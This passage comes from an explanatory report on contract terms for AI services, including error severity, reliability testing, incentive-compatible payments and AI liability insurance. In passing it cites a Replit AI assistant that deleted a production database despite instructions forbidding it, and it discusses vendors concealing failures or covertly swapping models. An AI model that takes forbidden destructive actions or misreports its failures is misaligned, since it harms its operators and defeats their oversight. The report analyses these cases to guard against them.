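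Pieces is right that the industry has no common definition of "severe", but this makes its own figure harder for a hospital to interpret. A pilot at the University of California, Davis shows how much could depend on the definition. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians there used an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians assessed 356 of the 7,545 drafts and found errors posing a risk of serious harm in 19 of them, or about 1 in 19. That is more than 5,000 times the rate Pieces advertised.

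The comparison doesn't refute Pieces' claim, because the Davis physicians used the scribe for clinic notes rather than hospital summaries, assessed their own consultations, and rated each error by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. But one vendor's software seems unlikely to be thousands of times better than another's, and different definitions could easily explain much of the gap. *Beyond human ears*, a review of AI scribes, cites hallucination rates of around 1% to 3% and notes that even these vary with what researchers count, since some include omissions and others don't.

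### How far testing can go

Aircraft engineers met this problem long before hospitals did. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a requirement that certain aircraft systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They ask what an observer with no prior knowledge should conclude after watching a program run for t₀ hours without a failure. Under their assumptions, the chance that it will run for another t hours without one is:

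t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for a given time without failing has an even chance of running that long again without failing. Testers who wanted even odds of a billion failure-free hours would first need to observe a billion failure-free hours, which is about 114,000 years. By the same reasoning, a system that has handled 10,000 claims without a severe failure has only a 10% chance of handling the next 90,000 without one.

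Fixing each failure as it appears helps, but progressively less. In one set of test data, Littlewood and Strigini found that engineers had to test a program for 22 times its average time between failures to reach an early level of reliability. By the time the program was almost four times as reliable, total testing time had grown to 70 times its new, longer average. Engineers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures first, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years.

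A vendor's good record isn't enough evidence either. If ten earlier products all met a strict requirement, and the buyer knows nothing else, the probability that the next one will meet it is (10 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 92%. That is reassuring for an ordinary purchase, but much too weak to support a claim of one failure in 100,000.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny that their 1993 paper ruled out ever demonstrating a failure rate below about 1 in 10,000, as some readers thought. The rate that testers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. Littlewood and Strigini also point out that computers have made long tests much easier to run, so doubts about whether the test judges results correctly become more important. The insurer could have the system summarise 300,000 old claims in a few days, but it couldn't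 get reliable grades for all of them.

A contract should therefore not include a limit that neither party can check. It is more honest to state the rate the tests support, say 1 in 1,000, and use other terms to reduce the chance and cost of a severe failure.

### Sorting errors by severity

The simplest of these terms divides errors into classes and treats each class differently. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a scribe that recorded 46 of 2,160 details (about 2%) incorrectly in simulated consultations. Nine of the errors were wrong dates of birth. In another, the scribe recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies. A single error rate would count the missing allergy the same as a wrong date of birth.

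The insurer might use three classes:

| Class | Example in a claim summary | Limit | How the insurer checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | The wrong name for a repair garage | 2% of summaries | The ordinary random sample |
| Major | A repair cost that is wrong by more than $500 | 0.3% of summaries | No major errors in 1,000 random summaries, or a larger sample that allows a few |
| Severe | A serious injury that the system invents or leaves out | No percentage | Targeted tests, staff reports, and an investigation of every case |

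Deciding which class an error belongs to is difficult. The Davis physicians rated errors from 0 to 5 for potential harm. They gave a 4 to a note that wrongly stated a patient had diabetes and a 3 to one that wrongly stated a patient was on methadone, but another physician could reasonably reverse those scores. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and that other hospitals would need to calibrate them.

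It would be better to classify errors by the decisions they would lead a reader to make, as the glucose standard's error grid suggests. The insurer could call an error severe if it would probably lead a claims handler who believed the summary to wrongly pay or refuse at least $25,000. The error should count as severe even if a colleague happened to catch it, because otherwise the classification would depend on luck. The parties can settle these classes when they test the error definition on old cases before signing.

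The definition also has to include omissions. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on real questions that general physicians had sent to specialists. Following the systems' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. In more than 80% of the severe errors, the AI failed to recommend something it should have. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so a cautious system that gives little advice isn't necessarily safe.

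*IatroBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in six models. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 on its scale for harmful advice and 1.13 for harmful omissions. The grader was Claude Opus, which also had the best score for omissions, so the ranking of the models is somewhat suspect. At Davis, however, nine of the 23 most serious errors were hallucinations and seven were omissions. The balance appears to depend on the task, and a contract that lists only false statements could miss most of the harm.

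### What a weighted score can hide

Instead of setting separate limits, the parties can give each error penalty points according to its severity and add up the points. Translation buyers often use such scores. A vendor can then trade a few more minor errors for fewer major ones, which a buyer may well want.

But the weights are usually far too close together to represent severe failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives violations of low, medium and high severity weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. With those weights, System A would score 250 penalty points for its 1,000 slips. System B would score 257.5, only 3% more, although its errors cost 51 times as much. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a hard constraint, because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99%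 of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

The Davis pilot had the same problem. Taylor and colleagues scored each note's quality out of 4, and the median was 4.0. A note with one error of the highest severity would still score 3. Only 11 notes scored below 3, so at least eight of the 19 with a serious error would have passed if a hospital had set its pass mark at 3.

Weighting errors by their dollar cost corrects the proportions but makes the score vary enormously from sample to sample. System B costs the insurer $5.10 a claim. A random sample of 500 claims will usually contain about five $10 slips and nothing worse, giving an estimate of 10 cents a claim. If the sample happens to include one $50,000 error, the estimate jumps to about $100. No sample of this size can give an estimate close to $5.10, so the score would be a poor basis for the vendor's fee. Weighted scores are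 better suited to minor and major errors, with severe ones handled separately.

### Errors that must never happen

A zero-tolerance list names errors that count as a breach even if they happen only once. The FDA uses one for glucose monitors, but it applies the list to a study of limited size, while a contract would apply it to every claim for as long as the contract lasts. The insurer handles 120,000 claims a year, so even a system with a true rate of one severe failure per 100,000 claims would have about a 70% chance of breaching the contract in any given year.

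A vendor that expects to breach will raise its price, refuse difficult claims, or hide the breach. Suppose the contract charges $50,000 for each listed failure, and the insurer discovers one in ten unreported failures. Reporting a failure costs the vendor $50,000, while hiding it costs $5,000 on average. Raising the charge to $500,000 doesn't help, because hiding a failure would still cost a tenth as much as reporting it.

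Charging the vendor less for a failure it reports promptly than for one it conceals would encourage reporting. If the charges were $2,000 and $50,000, hiding a failure would cost the vendor $5,000 on average, so reporting it would be cheaper. The insurer would then bear most of the loss from a reported failure, but it may still be better off because it learns about the fault while there is time to stop it affecting more claims. The charge for concealment should apply only when the vendor knew of the failure, or it would also punish vendors for faults they had missed.

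A vendor can hide a severe failure less visibly by reporting it in a lower severity class. For example, it might argue that an omitted fracture was only "major" because the claimant recovered quickly. This is another reason to define severity by the likely decision rather than the eventual outcome. An independent grader should assign the class, preferably without knowing how many severe failures the vendor already has.

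The insurer's own staff may also hide failures. A claims handler who approved a bad summary has little reason to report it if the first question will be why nobody checked the file.

Defenders of zero tolerance could fairly reply that some failures are unacceptable, and that permitting even a small number makes them look routine. Their case is strongest where the vendor can prevent the failure by ordinary means. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. A model can ignore an instruction, but it can't delete a database if its account lacks permission. The insurer could likewise require the vendor to block any payment over $10,000, and any letter rejecting a claim, until a person approves it. The vendor can reasonably promise that such a block will always work, and the insurer can test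 it by trying to get round it. A promise that the model will never misread a medical report is much less credible.

### Riskier groups

Severe failures rarely spread evenly across cases. Suppose eight of System B's ten severe failures fall among 2,000 handwritten injury claims, and the other two among the remaining 98,000 claims. If the insurer checks a random 600 of the handwritten injury claims, it has about a 94% chance of finding at least one of the eight. If it draws the 600 from all 100,000 claims instead, it has only about a 6% chance of finding any of the ten.

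A separate limit for the small group of claims where severe failures are most likely is much easier to enforce than a general one. By the rule of three, 600 claims from that group with no severe failures would show that its severe failure rate is below 1 in 200. This works only if somebody knows in advance which claims belong in the group.

As with the Spanish claims, the insurer has to reweight the results to estimate the total number of severe failures. Say it finds four in 1,000 of the handwritten injury claims and none in 1,000 of the others. It graded half of all the handwritten injury claims, so the estimate is eight failures. Combining the samples without reweighting would give an estimate of 200. Zhao (2026) explains in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that tests designed to trigger failures can also measure reliability if testers reweight the results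 to match real use.

This estimate tells the insurer a lot about the claims it was worried about but little about the other 98,000. With no failures found in 1,000 of those, their severe failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 294 claims. The insurer should therefore move some of its checks each quarter to claims that nobody considers risky.

### Human review of high-stakes cases

The insurer could have a person check some summaries against the file before anyone acts on them. Reviewing all 2,000 handwritten injury claims would take about 333 hours and cost $20,000 at $60 an hour. If reviewers catch three-quarters of the eight severe failures in those claims, they would prevent about $300,000 in losses. Reviewing all 100,000 claims would cost about $1 million and prevent only about $375,000 in severe losses.

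Reviewers also miss errors. Providers in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* considered their AI scribe safe as long as someone reviewed every note. Of the 960 notes at Davis for which the vendor could supply figures, physicians left 143 (15%) unedited. They may have read these notes and found nothing to change, since about two-thirds of the notes that physicians assessed had no faults. But individual physicians changed between 2% and 69% of the words on average, which suggests that some checked much more closely than others or that their standards differed widely.

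Physicians can also make an AI's advice worse. In a randomized study, Wu and colleagues had 101 physicians write treatment plans with and without AI. Those with AI did better than those using conventional resources, but they often left out valuable suggestions from the AI and still scored below many AI systems working alone. Human review is therefore not a complete safeguard against severe failures. The insurer can test its reviewers by putting a few known errors in their queue and counting how many they find, as long as it removes those errors before anyone pays a claim.

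If the insurer counts only the errors that remain after its staff have corrected the summaries, their corrections improve the vendor's score. The contract should base the score on the system's drafts before review, and count a severe error as severe even if a reviewer caught it.

### Duties after a single failure

One severe failure is far too little evidence to estimate a rate, but it is enough reason to investigate. The contract can attach duties to a single event without deciding whether the vendor is at fault:

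- Either party must tell the other within one working day of suspecting a severe failure.
- The vendor must preserve the input, the output, the logs and the model version.
- The insurer may return that kind of claim to staff until the parties understand the cause, and pays nothing for the paused work.
- The vendor must search earlier claims for the same fault and report what it finds.

The search is probably the most valuable duty. If the system omitted an injury because it skips the back of a double-sided form, it has probably omitted other claimants' injuries too. The duty should begin with reasonable suspicion, since proof may take months. Some suspicions will be wrong, and the parties will have paused the work unnecessarily.

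The vendor should also warn the insurer about severe failures at its other customers, without naming those customers. Suppose 50 insurers use the system, and a particular fault harms each of them about once in ten years. No single insurer would learn much from its own experience, but the vendor would see about five cases a year.

Near misses provide still more information. If reviewers catch nine severe errors for every one that gets past them, the insurer has nine warnings for each loss, provided that somebody records them. The insurer shouldn't tie fees or staff bonuses to the number of reports, because either side could then lower the number by discouraging staff from reporting. A rise may mean that the system has got worse or that staff have become more willing to report.

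### Looking for failures nobody has seen yet

Zhao distinguishes tests that look for faults from tests that estimate how often a system will fail in use. Tests that look for faults should be unrepresentative, with cases chosen to expose as many weaknesses as possible. For claims, the system might have to summarise files with contradictory medical reports, missing pages, or two claimants with the same name.

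In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all 16 times correctly if it tried each question in a family four times. On this measure, the five models averaged 86%.

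Small differences between models on a single try became large when the models had to get all 16 answers right. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on the first measure and 29.4 points behind on the second. The second may be closer to what buyers experience if their staff use a system on similar cases every day.

The results can't predict how often a model will fail on the insurer's claims, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong while they were writing the test. But the pattern of failures is useful. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time. If its errors had been scattered at random, it would have got 16 in a row right only about 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time, because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a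 model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions that it got right only some of the time.

The insurer can find many unstable errors by summarising high-value claims several times and sending a person any that produce conflicting summaries. This won't catch an error the system makes every time. A different vendor's model might catch it, but models often fail on the same questions. In one family, 15 of 18 models failed the same variant. Littlewood and Strigini describe similar results for programs written by separate teams, which tend to fail together on difficult inputs. If two systems each miss one serious injury in 1,000, the insurer can't assume that both will miss the same injury only once in a million.

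Repeated runs can also help to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) first estimate the probability that each test request will produce a particular bad output. A request that gives a dangerous answer once in 100 runs has a probability of about 1%, but an ordinary test would most likely record it as safe. The researchers use the ten requests with the highest probabilities to estimate how quickly the highest probability rises as the number of requests grows. After a logarithmic transformation, the points lie close to a straight line, which the researchers extend to estimate the highest probability among, say, 100,000 requests.

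They tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all their tests of this kind, their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high because they make a system look safer than it is.

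The insurer could summarise 1,000 old injury claims 100 times each, use an AI grader to look for omitted injuries, and have people check the summaries it flags. The resulting estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten, so it is no basis for a penalty, but it could justify keeping human review for another year. A more basic limitation is that Jones and colleagues assume future requests will resemble the ones in the test, so their forecast can't account for a failure that starts when hospitals introduce a new medical form.

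## Which payment rules reward real quality?

The insurer's vendor can usually lower its error rate by spending more, for example on a better model or a second check of each summary. A profit-seeking vendor will compare the cost of an improvement with the extra money it would earn under the contract. The same vendor can therefore deliver very different systems under two contracts that have the same 2% limit but pay differently for improvements.

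### Cliffs and sliding scales

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the insurer pays $100,000 a month for 10,000 summaries and each false summary costs it $100. The insurer grades a random sample of 500. Under a *cliff*, the vendor loses $40,000 if the sample contains more than 10 errors and nothing otherwise. Under a *sliding scale*, the vendor loses $2,000 for every error in the sample.

| True error rate | Average monthly loss under the cliff | Average monthly loss under the sliding scale |
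|---|---|---|
| 1% | $500 | $10,000 |
| 2% | $16,700 | $20,000 |
| 3% | $35,400 | $30,000 |
| 4% | $39,600 | $40,000 |

Under the cliff, a vendor that cuts its error rate from 4% to 3% saves only about $4,200 a month, because it will still fail the test nearly every time. Cutting the rate from 3% to 2% saves $18,700, and going below 1% saves almost nothing more. Under the sliding scale, the vendor gains $10,000 for every percentage point it cuts.

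Each error in the sample represents about 20 in the month, which cost the insurer $100 each, so the $2,000 matches the insurer's loss. The vendor then has a reason to make any improvement that costs less than the errors it prevents. Under the cliff, a vendor may spend too much or too little. A vendor at 3% would spend $15,000 a month to reach 2%, although that saves the insurer only $10,000. A vendor at 4% wouldn't spend $7,000 to reach 3%, although that would also save the insurer $10,000.

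The sliding scale also makes payments more predictable. A vendor with an error rate of exactly 2% loses $40,000 in about five months out of twelve under the cliff and nothing in the others, while under the sliding scale it usually loses between $8,000 and $32,000 a month. Because the sliding scale deducts money even when the vendor is on target, the vendor will want a higher base fee. Alternatively, the parties can agree on a $2,000 bonus for each error below ten.

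Its main drawback is that each error in the sample now changes the payment by $2,000, so the two sides have a reason to dispute every one. The rule also rewards only what graders count, so Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning about neglected tasks still applies.

### Paying for successes, refunds and the right to cancel

If the insurer instead pays $10 for each correct summary and nothing for a wrong one, an error costs the vendor $10 and the insurer $100. Cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% would earn the vendor an extra $1,000 a month and prevent $10,000 of losses for the insurer, so the vendor will skip many worthwhile improvements.

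Payment per success also replaces the vendor's temptation to refuse hard claims with a temptation to attempt them, even when a refusal would be better for the insurer. A hard claim with a 15% chance of an error still earns the vendor $8.50 on average, while a refusal earns nothing. If a false summary costs the insurer $500, the expected loss is $75, well above the $20 it costs to have staff write the summary.

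If the vendor refunds $10 for each wrong summary the insurer finds, and the insurer finds one in ten, an error costs the vendor only $1 on average. Basing refunds on the random sample of one in 20 summaries, and multiplying each refund by 20, brings the average back to $10.

The right to cancel puts the vendor's future profit at risk. If the vendor earns $15,000 in profit a month and 24 months remain, cancellation costs it $360,000, far more than any monthly credit. With two months left, it costs $30,000. The threat also has to be believable. If the vendor fails twice and the insurer stays because switching would take a year, the vendor learns that it can probably fail again without losing the contract.

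### When a fine becomes a price

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) tested what happens when a small penalty replaces a vague obligation. The study followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock. When parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the children, but the contract didn't mention any consequence for the parents.

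For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late. The centres added it to a monthly bill of 1,400 shekels, and dropped the fine after week 16.

| Late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
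| Four centres that never had a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations, and their data can't show which is right. Parents may have limited their lateness before the fine because they didn't know what a centre would do if they were late too often, and the fine suggested that nothing worse would happen. Or they may have seen the teacher's waiting as a favour they shouldn't abuse, until the fine turned it into a service they could buy.

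Ten shekels was a reasonable price for a late pickup, since a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour and parents rarely came after half past four. But the owner kept the money, and the teacher who waited got none. Similarly, a service credit can nominally compensate the insurer while its claims handlers do the extra work of correcting summaries.

The lost-favour explanation probably doesn't apply to a commercial contract, where everything has a price from the start, but the other explanation applies more easily. If a 10% credit is the only consequence in the contract, the vendor knows the worst that can happen. When a cheaper model saves it $15,000 a month and the extra credits average $10,000, it will use the cheaper model and pay the credits. The overturned trial ruling in Indiana treated IBM's damages in much the same way.

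Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a large enough fine would work. In later online surveys that described the same situation, people said they would be late less often if there were a fine, though they may not do what they say. The experiment is another reason not to rely on credits alone, but it is weak evidence that credits make AI vendors careless.

### Payments as hypothesis tests

A vendor can promise its best model and then secretly send some of the work to a cheaper one. The buyer sees only the outputs, and even the best model can produce a bad one by chance. Economists call this problem *moral hazard*. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, calculate how much a buyer has to pay to remove the temptation. They assume *limited liability*, meaning that the buyer can pay nothing for bad work but can't make the vendor pay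 a penalty.

In the simplest case, each task passes or fails and the buyer pays t for a pass. The better model passes with probability p and costs the vendor c₁ per task. The cheaper one passes with probability q and costs c₂. The vendor does at least as well with the better model if:

t × p − c₁ ≥ t × q − c₂, which means t ≥ (c₁ − c₂) / (p − q)

*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) compares two models on a public test of coding agents. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61% of the tasks at an average cost of $27.03 each, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50% at $8.05. To make the better model worth using for the provider, the buyer would have to pay about $173 per solved task, which is the $18.98 difference in cost divided by the 0.11 difference in success rate. That averages $105 per attempt, almost four times what the better model costs to run. The price is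 so high because one result is weak evidence of which model produced it.

A *hypothesis test* is a rule for choosing between two explanations of some data. Here the explanations are that the promised model did the work and that a cheaper one did. Saig and colleagues prove that the best payment rule is an optimal hypothesis test multiplied by a sum of money. If the buyer wants to keep the largest possible payment as low as it can, that sum is:

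the most the vendor could save by cheating / (1 − chance of not paying an honest vendor − chance of paying a cheating one)

For a single coding task this gives $18.98 / (1 − 0.39 − 0.50), the same $173.

A larger sample makes both mistakes less likely, so less money has to be at stake. Suppose the insurer's vendor promises a system with a 1% error rate but could save $20,000 a month by supplying one with a 3% error rate. Under the best rule, the insurer pays in full if a sample of 500 contains nine errors or fewer. An honest vendor then loses the payment 3% of the time, and a cheating one receives it 7% of the time. The amount at stake has to be about $22,200 to deter cheating. If the cheaper system's error rate is 2%, the best cutoff is seven errors and the amount rises to $30,800, because the two systems are harder to tell apart.

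Saig and colleagues saw the same effect when they designed contracts for three sizes of the model CodeLlama. The easier of two sets of programming problems needed larger payments because the models' success rates on it were closer together. For general conversation, which GPT-4 graded from 1 to 10, the simplest good rule paid nothing for poor answers, a base amount for middling ones, and more for the best.

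They also show that a cliff is the best rule for limiting the largest payment, provided that a higher score always makes it more likely that a better model did the work. A sliding scale rewards improvement from any starting point, whereas a cliff stops a vendor from swapping in a known cheaper model. But suppose the vendor with $22,200 at stake finds a third system with a 2% error rate. Using it would cost the vendor about $11,400 a month in lost payments, so the vendor will switch if the system saves more than that. The theory can handle several alternatives at once, but only if the buyer knows how each would score.

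The buyer needs to know only an upper limit on the possible saving, not the vendor's exact costs. In the coding examples, not knowing the exact costs raised payments by about 15%.

### Making bad products unprofitable

A vendor often knows before signing a contract whether its product is good, while the buyer doesn't. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) examines how to discourage vendors of bad products from applying. In its example, a drug company can pay $10 million for a trial that wrongly approves 5% of ineffective drugs. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug expects to lose $5 million, so it doesn't apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to gain $40 million from the same trial, so it has a reason to apply.

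A free pilot gives the vendor of a bad AI system a reason to take the test, because the system might pass by chance. If it has a 5% chance of passing and the contract would bring the vendor $2 million in profit, each attempt is worth $100,000 on average. The buyer can discourage such attempts by making the test stricter or charging the vendor for it.

Bates and colleagues base their solution on the *e-value*, a score that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the product is bad. It is easiest to understand as a gambler's balance. Suppose a system is bad if it passes no more than half of its tasks. The gambler starts with $1 and, before each task, bets half of the balance at even odds that the system will pass. A pass multiplies the balance by 1.5 and a failure by 0.5. If the system passes exactly half the time, the gambler ends up with $1 on average. After nine passes in ten tasks,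 the gambler has 1.5⁹ × 0.5, or about $19.20, so the e-value is 19.2. A bad system has at most a 1 in 20 chance of producing an e-value of 20 or more.

The buyer can use the e-value to set the reward. If the test costs the vendor $10,000, passing nine of ten tasks would let it earn up to $192,000. The vendor of a bad system can expect to earn no more than the $10,000 it spent, so it can't expect to profit from taking the test. A system that passes 80% of the time multiplies the reward by an average of 1.3 per task, so its vendor can expect about $138,000 over ten tasks. Bates and colleagues prove that any contract that makes bad products unprofitable in this way pays an e-value multiplied by the cost of the test.

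But the rewards are very uneven. With only five passes in ten, the vendor would get back about $2,400. A small company with a good product might not want to take that risk.

### When the buyer can leave at any time

Statistical contracts are usually designed for a fixed term, but many buyers can cancel an AI subscription at any time. Velasevic and colleagues show that this freedom can cause payment rules that would otherwise work to fail.

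Suppose a buyer wants one problem solved, pays once on the first success, and then leaves. A model that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average, so the vendor's expected cost is the cost per attempt divided by p:

| | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Expected cost of one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | $27.03 | 0.61 | $44.31 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $8.05 | 0.50 | $16.10 |

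The vendor receives one payment whichever model it uses, so it makes about $28 more with the cheaper one. Raising the payment doesn't help, because it goes up equally for both models. The problem arises whenever the ratio of the better model's cost to the cheaper model's is larger than the ratio of their success rates. Here the better model costs 3.4 times as much and succeeds 1.2 times as often.

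Some pairs of models don't have this problem. Velasevic and colleagues also list Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a 72% success rate at $9.28 per attempt, and a higher setting of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 54% at $7.78. The expected cost of a success is $12.89 with Sonnet 4.5 and $14.41 with 3.7 Sonnet, so the vendor would choose the better model without any further incentive.

The buyer also may not always have reason to mind. If it can recognise a correct answer and failed attempts cost it nothing, the cheaper model gets the same result for less money. Opus fails 0.64 times on average before it succeeds, and the older model fails once, so Opus is worth the extra $28 only if each failed attempt costs the buyer more than about $78. A failed attempt could well cost the insurer that much, because it can't recognise a false summary by looking at it.

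For a fixed term, the expected payment is lowest when the buyer pays only if every task succeeds. Under this rule, a buyer who leaves at the first failure pays nothing. A vendor that expects this will limit its losses by using the cheaper model.

Velasevic and colleagues solve both problems with a running score that starts at 1. Each success multiplies the score by 0.50/0.61, or 0.82, and each failure multiplies it by 0.50/0.39, or 1.28. The score is a *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more likely the record is under the cheaper model than under the promised one. When the buyer leaves, the buyer pays a fixed bonus if the score is 1 or lower, and nothing otherwise. For these two models, the vendor gets the bonus if at least 56% of the tasks succeeded.

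They prove that no other rule can protect the buyer at every possible exit with a smaller maximum payment. If the buyer will certainly leave after 25 tasks, the bonus has to be about $1,130. An honest vendor earns it 77% of the time, or $860 on average. Pooling the evidence is therefore much less expensive than paying $173 for each success, which would average about $2,630. Uncertainty about when the buyer will leave raises the bonus.

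A real buyer might still hesitate to sign, because the bonus is the same however long the buyer stays. A buyer who tried a single task, liked the answer and left would owe more than $1,000. The bonus is flat because the rule minimises the largest payment rather than the average one. When Velasevic and colleagues minimised the average instead, the payment varied with the record of successes and failures.

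The vendor may hesitate too, because after 25 tasks an honest one has a 23% chance of getting nothing for work that cost it $676. The parties could protect the vendor by raising the cutoff above 1, but with these models they could raise it only to 1.28. Above that, a buyer who leaves after one task pays whether the task succeeded or failed, and no bonus is large enough to make the better model worthwhile. A minimum term would allow a higher cutoff. If the buyer had to stay for 25 tasks, a cutoff of 10 would keep an honest vendor's risk of losing the bonus below 10%, but the bonus would have to be at least $9,400.

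Because a buyer may not know how the cheaper model performs, Velasevic and colleagues also let an auditor bet against the vendor's promise. The auditor needs only the promised success rate and a choice of how much to stake on each task. With a promised success rate of 61% and a well-chosen stake, the bet reproduces the multipliers of 0.82 and 1.28 exactly, and in their calculations a slightly wrong stake made little difference. But the buyer still needs both models' success rates and costs to work out how large the bonus should be.

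The experiments are calculations from published test results, and no real vendor worked under such a contract. The test had only 50 tasks, so the gap of 11 percentage points between the two models is uncertain. If the true gap were 5 points, the payment per success would have to be $380, and at 20 points it would be $95. The costs are what users paid for access to the models, so they probably include the developer's profit margin.

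In another calculation, a contract meant to make Sonnet 4.5 more profitable than one older model also made it more profitable than every other Claude model on the list. That result isn't guaranteed. In an invented example, a contract designed to rule out one cheap model could still leave the vendor better off with a model that was both worse and more expensive than the cheap one.

Velasevic and colleagues assume the buyer can set the terms and will leave at the worst possible moment for the contract. They also ignore the rest of the market, including the vendor's hope of renewal, so smaller bonuses may be enough in practice.

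### When the vendor chooses what to claim

*Truthful and Admissible Principal—Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that a contract can keep out bad products and still reward vendors for exaggerating. Suppose a vendor states how much its system improves an average score, and the buyer pays the cost of the test multiplied by the likelihood ratio for that claim. If the true improvement is half the size of the random noise in the test, an honest claim earns 1.28 times the cost on average, while a claim four times as large earns 2.72 times the cost. The inflated claim usually pays very little, but occasionally it pays enough to make its average higher.

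Ramdas designs rewards that are highest, on average, when the vendor claims its true improvement. Roughly, the vendor earns more the closer the result is to its claim than to no improvement. Under his formula, a vendor that claims twice its true improvement expects no profit, and one that claims more expects a loss. This holds even if neither party knows how noisy the test is.

The insurer could do something simpler by offering two fees and letting the vendor choose before the test:

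- $120,000 a month, minus $2,000 for each error in the sample
- $105,000 a month, minus $500 for each error in the sample

Both options pay $100,000 at ten errors. A vendor that expects five errors earns $7,500 more with the higher fee, and one that expects 15 earns $7,500 more with the lower fee. Its choice therefore shows whether it believes its error rate is below 2%. This works only if the insurer doesn't reject vendors for choosing the lower fee, since they would then choose the higher one to appear better than they are.

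Ramdas assumes that the vendor cares only about average profit, makes its claim before the test and can't manipulate the data. He leaves open what happens if the vendor can also choose when to stop the test, so his method can't simply be added to a contract that the parties may end at any time.

### Guarantees backed by insurance

Some vendors already guarantee their systems' accuracy and buy insurance to cover the cost if the systems fall short. *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026) describes a policy that covers AI vendors for up to €15 million in losses from defined performance failures. The policy pays out when a system misses an accuracy target that the vendor and its customer agreed in advance, according to The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. Mosaic's examples include a fraud detector guaranteed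 to catch at least 98% of fraudulent transactions and a quality-control system guaranteed to find 95% of defects. Before offering cover, the underwriters compare the system's past predictions with actual outcomes to judge whether the guarantee is realistic.

Other guarantees have different triggers. Munich Re's *aiSure* page lists Barker, which values luxury goods used as security for loans and pays the difference if a valuation is wrong. This is closer to a sliding scale, because the payment grows with the error. Armilla's *AI Insurance* page describes a warranty on a loan-decision model that pays compensation if accuracy drops below a verified threshold. In another Armilla example, an AI agent falls below its agreed order accuracy and sends orders to the wrong suppliers. The policy responds when clients claim their extra costs, so a low score alone wouldn't trigger it.

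The insurance company Cowbell offers a policy for small and medium-sized US businesses that use AI agents. Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, reports that the policy is triggered by an "AI Incident", which can be an inaccurate output, an action beyond the agent's authority or a gradual change in the model's behaviour. The reported trigger has no accuracy threshold and should suit severe failures better than an accuracy target does.

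Insurance helps when a vendor is too small to pay what it owes. A customer could negotiate a $5 million penalty with a start-up and then find that the start-up has only $200,000 in the bank. Armilla's *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance* makes this argument by distinguishing a contract, which states the promise, from a warranty, which funds the remedy.

But insurance can also weaken the incentive the penalty was meant to create. Under the cliff, cutting its error rate from 3% to 2% saves the vendor $18,700 a month. If a policy covered 80% of the penalties, the vendor would save only $3,700, unless the premium rose with its error rate. A buyer should ask what share of each penalty the vendor itself pays.

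These descriptions come mostly from companies that sell the cover, and none includes how often it has paid out. The cover may also be hard to get, since parts of the wider liability market are excluding AI losses. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) warns that the industry's withdrawal could hold back the use of AI.

### Caps, bargaining power and influence over the grades

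Most vendors will insist on capping their losses, which weakens the sliding scale's incentive to improve when error rates are high. If deductions stop at $25,000 a month, a vendor that cuts its error rate from 4% to 3% saves only about $1,000 instead of $10,000, because it will be at or near the cap either way. The insurer should therefore also have a right to cancel, which could apply if deductions reach the cap in, say, two quarters out of four.

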